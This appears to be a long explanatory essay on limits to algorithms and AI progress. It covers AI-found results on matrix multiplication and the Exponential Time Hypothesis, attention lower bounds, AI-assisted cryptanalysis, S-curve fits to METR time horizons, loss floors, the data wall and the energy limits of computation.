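For a long time, the bound in the last row was the only proved floor. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any method has to produce n² entries, and that the best further results showed only that it needs a constant multiple of that, such as 2.5n². Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. After OpenAI's October result, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed that no combination of the ingredients in OpenAI's proof could bring the exponent below 9/4. This barrier applied to one style of proof, so a different approach might still have reached 2.

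On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that no approach can beat 9/4, so ω is exactly 9/4. Maier describes the proof as an argument by contradiction about networks of simple arithmetic parts that test whether all the words in a list are different. Anyone with a method that beat 9/4 could use it to compress such a network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

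The paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, that minimum is about 3 million. Strassen's method uses 282 million, and the obvious method uses 1.07 billion. The theorem therefore settles the exponent, but at a size that real programs use, Strassen's count is still nearly a hundred times the proven minimum. The October result does not close this gap, because its proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). *Polynomial Packings* has since turned that result into an explicit algorithm, but Maier expects no change in practical computing.

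As with sorting, the theorem covers only a defined class of methods, those that add, subtract, multiply and divide, and that give the exact product for every pair of square matrices. A program can do better if most of the entries are zero, or if an approximate answer is good enough, as it often is in machine learning. The exponent also depends on the shapes of the matrices. In the class of products that includes a million-by-million matrix times a matrix with a thousand columns, the number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of entries in the larger matrix, according to the calculation in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*.

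A forecaster would also need to know how many matrices a model has to multiply to reach a given level of performance. The theorem does not constrain that number, and researchers reduce it whenever they improve algorithmic efficiency.

### Why most limits rest on conjectures

Few proofs of limits on algorithms exist, because each has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. One example is the theorem about lists that OpenAI's matrix proof relies on. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians recognised it as a result in its own right. For tasks like this, nobody had proved that a logic circuit has to grow faster than the length of its input. The new bound exceeds the input length n only by a factor that is a power of log n. Researchers suspect that many tasks need circuits of size n², or even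 2^n, but a proof of that is much further off.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that "we don't have the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds". Researchers therefore assume that one well-studied problem is hard and prove that others must be hard if it is, so the resulting bounds are conjectured.

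### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers most often chose the problem 3-SAT for this purpose. An instance consists of n switches and a list of conditions, called clauses. Each clause names three switches and a position for each, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on", and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every clause.

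Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster method from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618^n, or 2^(0.69n). For 100 switches, this lowers the count from about 10^30 to 8 × 10^20. Later methods reduced the 0.69 further.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this improvement has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest instances. A stronger version, SETH, covers clauses with k switches and states that the constant approaches 1 as k grows, which would mean that for long clauses no algorithm does much better than trying all the settings.

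To derive a limit on another problem, researchers translate 3-SAT into it. The Clique problem, for example, asks for the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. The translation works as follows:

1. For every clause, create three people, one for each way of satisfying it.
2. Introduce two people to each other if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other. "A is on" and "A is off" never meet.
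3. With m clauses, a group of m mutual acquaintances must contain one person from each clause, and no two of them disagree. The group therefore describes a setting of the switches that satisfies everything.
4. The network has 3m people, and an earlier theorem allows m to be kept proportional to n. A method for Clique that took fewer than exponentially many steps would therefore do the same for 3-SAT, which ETH forbids.

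Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. Their usual conclusion was that no algorithm can do much better than the one we have, which gave other researchers a reason to stop looking for a better one.

The main evidence for ETH was that nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it. In 2016 Fortnow wrote that researchers could not be completely confident in such assumptions, including SETH, but were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Nobody disproved them in the next ten years.

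### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved ETH. OpenAI presented the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, alongside discoveries in geometry and physics. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude research model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text) with no human input. OpenAI's model found an algorithm on the same day.

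Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the running time is

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

for some constant C, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The quantity that multiplies n in the exponent is no longer a constant. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c that ETH might name. OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. That refutes SETH directly, though SETH would have fallen anyway, because it implies ETH.

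Simpler proofs followed within days. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own.

The exponent shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and C set to 1, the factor in front of n is 0.75 for 2^64 switches, 0.5 for 2^256 and 0.31 for 2^1024. Even on this generous assumption, the new algorithm would overtake the 1985 method only at about 10^26 switches.

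The actual crossover is far higher. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's own analysis puts it above 10^10000 switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) improves on the original, but calculates that no algorithm of the same general design can gain anything on 3-SAT below about 2^6000 (10^1806) switches. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever write down a formula of that size. This physical bound is very loose, but it is enough to show that the new algorithm has no practical use.

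ETH never limited the software for solving such formulas. It concerned the hardest instances, while engineers mostly meet highly structured formulas, and their programs often solve ones with a million switches. The standard method, CDCL, sets switches one at a time. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

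A forecaster who had treated ETH as a practical limit would therefore have been wrong both before and after the refutation. Engineers were already solving formulas that looked impossible by the 2^(cn) estimate, and they kept using the same programs afterward.

### What happened to the limits built on ETH

When an assumption turns out to be false, the limits derived from it are no longer proved, but as Fortnow points out, they may still be true. Each has to be examined separately, and so far the outcomes have varied.

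Some were false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that researchers can translate into 3-SAT without making them much larger, so these problems get faster algorithms too. One is Independent Set, the problem of finding the largest group of people who are all strangers to each other. Swapping strangers and acquaintances turns Independent Set into Clique, so the limit on Clique derived above was also false.

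Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in subexponential time, meaning that the part of its running time that depends on k grows more slowly than any exponential. Others soon published a disproof that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now shows that Cao and Chen were right. A researcher who trusted the ETH-based result would have had no reason to keep looking for such an algorithm.

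Other limits are where they were. The new algorithm gives nothing for the shortest round trip through n cities, where the best methods still take about 2^n steps. The obstacle is the size of the translation. In *Monotone Local Search*, the natural way to express that a solution must be connected uses about n log n switches. Putting n log n in place of n in the formula above gives an exponent of roughly

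n log n × log log n / √log n = n × √log n × log log n,

which is larger than n. Translating such a problem into 3-SAT and solving it there would be slower than the methods people already have.

Many of the old limits also survive in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε > 0. The October algorithm is far from refuting this, because for large n, dividing n by √log n reduces it far less than raising it to the power 0.99. If the hypothesis holds, the same translations give slightly lower limits, such as that Clique cannot be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps. These are also conjectured bounds, supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a better algorithm.

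As with predictions about lithography and disks, the cases that make news are not a random sample, so they don't show that conjectured limits on algorithms tend to fall. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists other 2026 results that broke an expected limit. They are methods for multiplying whole numbers and for computing exact Fourier transforms in fewer than n log n steps, which had long seemed to be the minimum. But experts had also expected matrix multiplication to approach n² steps, and the true limit turned out to be higher.

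### Attention and the length of texts

One result that rested on SETH concerned the design of language models. Most of these models use a step called attention, which scores every pair of tokens in the text to determine how much each token should influence the others. The number of pairs, and therefore the computing time for this step, grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion.

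In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that whether an algorithm can compute attention in far fewer than n² steps depends on the size of the numbers that go into the scores. If the numbers are small enough, an algorithm can compute attention very accurately in a time that grows only slightly faster than n, the length of the text. If they may be somewhat larger, and SETH is true, no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0.

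The link between switches and pairs of tokens is less strange than it looks. Results of this kind usually start from a simpler problem, orthogonal vectors, in which a program searches two lists of N vectors for a pair whose product is zero. The product here is the sum of the products of matching entries. A SAT formula turns into this problem in four steps:

1. Divide the n switches into two halves, and list all 2^(n/2) settings of each half.
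2. For each setting, write a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
3. A vector from the first list and one from the second have a product of zero exactly when at least one of them has a 0 for every clause. Together, the two settings then satisfy the whole formula.
4. Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors. Checking all pairs takes N² = 2^n steps, the same as trying every setting. A method that took N^(2−ε) steps would solve the formula in 2^((1−ε/2)n), which SETH forbids when the clauses are long.

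Attention scores use the same kind of product, and Alman and Song extended the limit to attention through a related problem, the search for vectors that lie close together.

The lower bound showing that attention needs nearly N² steps depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), an unproved conjecture about how quickly logical formulas can be solved. If SETH is false, the bound loses its proof, but that alone does not give anyone a faster attention algorithm. The proof translates formulas into lists of vectors, so a faster way of solving formulas would not help with two arbitrary lists of vectors or a page of text. Researchers could still assume directly that the vector problem needs nearly N² steps, but they would have one less reason to believe it.

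The bound applied only to accurate computation of standard attention with numbers above a certain size. Designers were already building models in which each token attends to only part of the text, or which replace attention with something that takes less computation, and the theorem did not cover these models even while SETH was unrefuted. Whether such models perform as well has to be tested by experiment. Someone who argued in 2024 that AI could not handle very long texts because attention is provably quadratic also had to assume that SETH was true and that no adequate substitute for accurate attention existed.

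### Cryptography

Most people would welcome faster algorithms for sorting or attention, but cryptography depends on attackers having no fast way to undo a cipher. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists for the systems in everyday use. The energy needed to try every 256-bit key does not protect a cipher against a method that tries far fewer keys or none at all.

RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, is a simple example. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages and forge the signatures. Multiplying primes is easy, but no published method for ordinary computers factors a well-chosen product of 2,048 bits in a reasonable time. As with ETH, the evidence that the problem is hard is mainly that many people have tried to find a fast method and failed. ETH concerns only the hardest instances,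 whereas cryptographers need almost every key that a user might generate to be hard to break.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had begun to find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms. Earlier it had found errors in the programs that implement them, which programmers can correct without changing the mathematics. One result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. Halving 128-bit security, for example, reduces the steps an attack needs from 2^128 to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

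The attack on HAWK had almost the opposite effect from the refutation of ETH, which removed an exponential limit but changed nothing at the sizes people use. The attack still takes exponential time, but it drastically reduced the estimate of how long a key of a given size would resist. A limit on how running time grows is not enough to determine whether a 1,024-bit key is safe.

In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring many such keys together.

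A broader announcement followed on 5 December 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, and have not disclosed their methods or which algorithms are affected. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

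Without the details, outsiders cannot tell whether these weaknesses reduce a key's strength, as the one in HAWK does, or go further. Both companies responded by bringing forward their move to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. They now plan to complete the move in the first half of 2027. The joint statement describes those standards as unaffected, but their security also depends on problems that experts believe, but have not proved, to be hard.

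## Limits read off a trend: loss floors, S-curves and the supply of data

Forecasters derive trend-based limits on AI by extending past results to the point where a curve flattens or the date when some input runs out. No law of nature supports these limits, and unlike conjectured bounds, they are not precise mathematical statements that someone may one day prove or refute. Such a limit deserves trust only if the past results contain some information about where the curve will flatten, and they often contain almost none.

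### Two curves and two ceilings

The usual model of growth that slows down is the logistic curve, one of a family of S-shaped curves called sigmoids. A quantity y that follows it grows at the rate

k × y × (1 − y/M),

where k is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. While y is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Growth is fastest at the turning point, where y is half of M.

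The table compares two logistic curves with an exponential. All three start at 1 with k = 0.5.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 12 | 80.3 | 288 | 403 |
| 20 | 99.6 | 957 | 22,026 |

At time 4 the two logistic curves differ by 6 per cent, although their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Someone measuring to within 10 per cent could not tell the curves from each other or from exponential growth. By time 8 the difference is obvious, but the lower curve has already risen more than a third of the way to its ceiling.

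In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain that early data can be used to estimate the growth rate but contain hardly any information about the ceiling, M, because M affects growth only through y/M, which is still small when the current level, y, is far below the ceiling. They also describe curves for which early data contain no information about the ceiling. If growth stays exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to slow, two otherwise identical curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 coincide until the first reaches 50, and even flawless measurements before that point could not separate them. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to those measurements would still get a ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula.

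Such a late slowdown is plausible. Early adopters of a technology often differ from later ones, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how many others will follow.

### How far off fitted ceilings are

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the error in logistic fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the error in the ceiling is below 20 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. However, a forecaster cannot be sure that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. The rule also assumes that growth is logistic.

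S-curves fitted to real data tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), who estimates in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them over 22 years, warns that every fitting program has this bias. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

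Sandberg and colleagues found a similar bias in a simulation. They took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, which rose to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Individual estimates varied much more, though none could be off by more than 1 because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2.

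Forecasts made outside the laboratory have been less accurate. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 estimated that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million, but a year later the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the turning point of a fitted curve typically falls close to the present, and its ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a minimum, unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply from the start.

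The best way to find the ceiling of a growth curve is to understand the process behind it. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, and a wind turbine's efficiency cannot exceed the Betz limit. When an independent argument sets the ceiling, we need the data only to estimate how fast growth is approaching it.

### S-curves fitted to AI progress

Recent progress in AI provides a test of this method. METR, a non-profit research group, tracks the difficulty of the software tasks that AI models can do in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

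Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that its turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve matched the data more closely than METR's exponential, but they caution that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed turning point, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, is above the fitted ceiling.

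Ge and colleagues also built a model with two S-curves, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, where the language model works through a problem in writing before it answers. They multiplied the curves because they thought reasoning amplifies the basic abilities. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. By November no plateau had appeared. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on much longer tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

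METR's time horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the conclusion that growth had not slowed is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

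Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and the failure of those curves doesn't prove that the exponential will continue. An exponential fitted to the same data is also just a trend. METR does not fit logistic curves because small differences in the early data produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

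The two-part model does help explain what keeps a trend going. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points keeps growing rapidly until the last turning point and then flattens. On this view, reasoning took over when the gains from larger models and more data were fading, much as perpendicular recording took over in hard disks. Whether growth continues then depends on whether researchers find another improvement of the same size, which can't be predicted by fitting a curve to the earlier improvements.

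*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not address this difficulty. It starts from the correct premise that nothing grows exponentially forever and concludes that AI will level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge. One commenter agrees that growth will be S-shaped but expects it to level off far above human ability. The premise supports both positions equally well because it does not specify the level at which growth stops.

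The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. A test score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so a graph of scores must flatten even if the models keep improving. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours form an exponential when plotted in hours but a straight line in doublings. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without measuring how much better one is than another. If so, "levelling off" has no definite meaning until somebody justifies a scale.

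### The loss formula

Loss is easier to study than capability, because it has a fixed definition and researchers can compare many training runs of different sizes. The best-known formula comes from work that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published in 2022. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss of the trained model.
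- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having too few.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra losses shrink.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, also known as the irreducible loss.

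*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the original values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Making both the model and the text ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute, and gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The loss has fallen by only 6 per cent, but the part above the floor has halved. Estimating how much further the loss can fall therefore requires an accurate value of the floor, E.

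### Why a floor exists

The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a source prints A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter of the time, at random. A model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an average loss of

0.75 × (−ln 0.75) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56.

Suppose a source produces the letter A 75 per cent of the time and B the rest. A model that gives each letter an even chance has an average loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gives A a 90 per cent chance has a loss of 0.65. Predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.56, which is the entropy of the source, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

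Shannon's information theory extends this to every random source. The average loss equals the source's entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, and the penalty is never negative. The entropy is therefore a proven floor on loss, as long as the text comes from a source with fixed probabilities.

That condition is an idealisation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that natural language has no entropy of its own, because no true probability distribution generates it. People write it for different purposes and in changing circumstances. Researchers can define an entropy only for a model of language, or estimate one from how losses level off.

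### Why nobody knows where it is

The fitted E is such an estimate, and later work has already revised it. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues extracted Hoffmann's data points from the original paper and re-estimated E at about 1.82. Barkeshli and colleagues also get 1.82 from those data, with β at 0.37 instead of 0.28.

The change in the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82 matters a great deal for extrapolation. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the new constants give a loss of 1.97, only 2 per cent above the old figure, but they reduce the distance to the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. Under the 2022 constants, a run with 100 times the compute would reach 1.81, which is roughly the floor for a run of any size under the new constants.

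The estimate is unstable because a change in E can be offset by a change in the exponents. Over a limited range, a curve that falls slowly towards a low floor looks much like one that falls quickly towards a higher floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives an extreme example from particle physics, where researchers trained models to sort jets of particles into 210 classes. Some jets are ambiguous, so the true floor must be above zero. Yet values of E from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the results almost equally well.

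Leaving E out does not help. The formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 has no such constant, so it implies that loss can fall to zero. Barkeshli and colleagues find that omitting the floor can make an exponent look half as large as it is.

Researchers also disagree about the rest of the formula. The Chinchilla law adds the losses from model size and from text as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) reports that this makes predictions too high or too low at the edges of the tested range, and that adding one exponent linking N and D reduces extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend abandoning the formula. On losses held back from the same data, their small neural network was almost twice as accurate as the formula, but it has no interpretable constants and no E.

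These improvements help a company predict its next training run from smaller ones. They are less useful for estimating the final loss floor, because several formulas can agree throughout the tested range and diverge beyond it.

### What the floor does not limit

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) states that a fit, including its loss floor, holds only for a fixed family of model designs, mix of training text and training method. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted results from the same collection of educational web pages and got a floor of 3.18 for models that could see 50 tokens at a time, and 2.80 for models that could see 100. The text was equally predictable in both cases, but a model that sees more of the preceding text generally has more to base its prediction on. The training and fitting methods also differed.

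They also measured floors for artificial texts. Text generated by a small language model had a floor of about 4. Text in which each token depended only on the one before had a floor of 5.40, which a model could reach by learning only a table of word pairs. The simplest text had the highest floor because it contained the least information about what would come next.

A record of fair dice rolls has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, per roll. A program that always gives each number a one-in-six chance reaches this floor immediately. Hoffmann's floor for human text is close to the same value, but reaching it would take enormous knowledge. We therefore can't tell from the value of a floor how capable a system that reached it would be.

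Some text is also much harder to predict than its entropy suggests. Suppose a page contains the product of two large primes, followed by the primes in order of size. The product determines the primes, so they add nothing to the entropy, but a model could predict them only by factoring the product. Shannon's floor ignores the computation this takes, so a system that reached the floor would be able to do things that the people who wrote the text could not.

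In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) similarly thinks that a model at the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive work. This is his judgement rather than a result, but the irreducible loss seems unlikely to keep capability low. If AI stalls, the more likely reason is that developers cannot get close enough to that loss, or that lowering the loss stops producing the abilities they want.

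### Why loss follows a power law

A theory that explained the formula could also show how far to trust it. In A/N^α and B/D^β, every tenfold increase in N or D shrinks the extra loss by a constant proportion, a pattern known as a power law. One popular explanation traces it to a power law in the data:

1. Text draws on many separate facts and skills. Suppose that the one ranked r by frequency comes up in proportion to 1/r^(1+a), for some positive a.
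2. A model with room for the n most common ones still lacks the rest.
3. The frequencies of all the rest add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^a.
4. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the extra loss falls as 1/N^a.

Word frequencies follow a power law, known as Zipf's law, which makes the first step plausible. But Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in loss without any in the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, and trained small language models to predict random walks through it. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the network or the walks did, and a power law fitted the results far better than an exponential decline.

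Another theory assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions, which a larger model can cover more finely. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to their experiment, since separate tokens form no obvious surface. Several mechanisms may produce similar curves. Without knowing which one operates in large language models, nobody can deduce the exponents or predict where the pattern will break, so the main reason to trust the formula is that it has worked so far.

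### The data wall

In the Chinchilla law, loss cannot keep falling unless D keeps growing, and people have written only so much text. The argument that AI will therefore hit a "data wall" has three premises:

1. The stock of usable human text is finite.
2. Developers will keep enlarging their training sets at about the present rate.
3. Better AI requires more of this text.

The second premise sets the date, and the third is a linking premise.

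In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allowed for differences in quality and some repeated use. If training sets kept growing as before, developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A simple formula shows what such a date depends on:

years left = ln(stock ÷ largest training set today) ÷ ln(growth factor per year).

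A training set of 15 trillion tokens that triples in size each year would match a stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2.7 years. A stock ten times as large would add only 2.1 years. If the training set grew by half each year instead, it would take 7.4 years to match the original stock. The projected date is therefore fairly insensitive to errors in the estimated stock, but very sensitive to the growth rate, which developers can change.

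Patel set out the pessimistic case in December 2023 as one side of an imaginary debate. His sceptic expected high-quality text to run out in 2024. The sceptic also extended scaling curves to estimate that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP of training, and so 100,000 times as much data as seemed to exist. AI has since gained that ability without that much text. Genewein and colleagues mention one batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in 2026, and no training run has come anywhere near 10^35 FLOP.

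Under the Chinchilla law, progress would not stop abruptly when new text ran out. With 300 trillion tokens, the term B/D^β falls to 0.036. If the model could grow without limit, the total loss would fall to about 1.73, which would remove 85 per cent of the reducible loss in the 70-billion-parameter example. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extends the fit to more than 200 times the 1.4 trillion tokens in that example.

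It is also too optimistic about model size, because a very large model can memorise a limited set of text instead of learning general patterns from it. *Practical Scaling Laws* includes an extra term for this effect,

c × N^γ/D^δ,

which grows with the model and shrinks as unique text is added. For a fixed amount of text, there is then a best model size, and a bigger model does worse.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes that they often do. The Chinchilla law assumes that each token is used only once, so the paper replaces D with an effective amount of data that accounts for repetition. Repetition gets more training out of the available text, but Patel's sceptic had already allowed for it and did not expect it to make up a 100,000-fold shortfall.

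### Data that models generate themselves

Reinforcement learning has done more to reduce how much a model's ability depends on human text. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The attempts become training data, so the supply depends on compute and suitable problems rather than on how much people have written.

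In Patel's debate, the believer argued that this method would become practical once a model got the right answer even one time in a hundred, because training could then build on those successes. The sceptic objected that nobody had shown the method could increase a model's underlying abilities. The believer's prediction has held up well. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained this way to reason, in September 2024, and Ge and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement in METR's figures to reasoning. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics.

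Another reply to the data wall comes from If Anyone Builds It's *But won't we run out of data*, an online companion to a book on AI risk. It argues that humans learn from far less data than AI models do, so a more efficient method must be possible. In the discussion below the "myth" essay, its author answers that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. That possibility weakens the comparison. The human example still shows that a learner does not need trillions of words in its own lifetime, but it does not show how long researchers will take to build an equally efficient machine.

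The same essay raises a stronger objection to self-generated data. A program could learn Go by playing against itself because the simulated game is the real game, but a simulation of the physical world is only as accurate as its assumptions, and testing a hypothesis in a laboratory takes time. Coding and mathematics are closer to Go because a computer can run the code or check the proof, while in much of biology or management no program can check an answer in seconds.

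Evidence from 2026 fits this distinction. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same report describes the newest models as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers may still run short of training data for such tasks, but the shortage would be of reliable judgements of success, and the figure of 300 trillion tokens of human text does not measure their supply.

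## What physics says about the size of a training run

Reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of human text, but it needs more compute because a model has to attempt each problem many times. Physics limits the compute of a training run because every operation uses energy and chips that share the work have to wait for signals from one another.

### Operations per joule

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, converts the Landauer bound into a limit on arithmetic:

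1. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits.
3. Intermediate results add a little, and Davidson rounds the total to 10 erasures per FLOP.
4. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

According to the note, current chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit. At that efficiency, a training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 10^13 joules, or 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. At the limit, it would use less than one kilowatt-hour.

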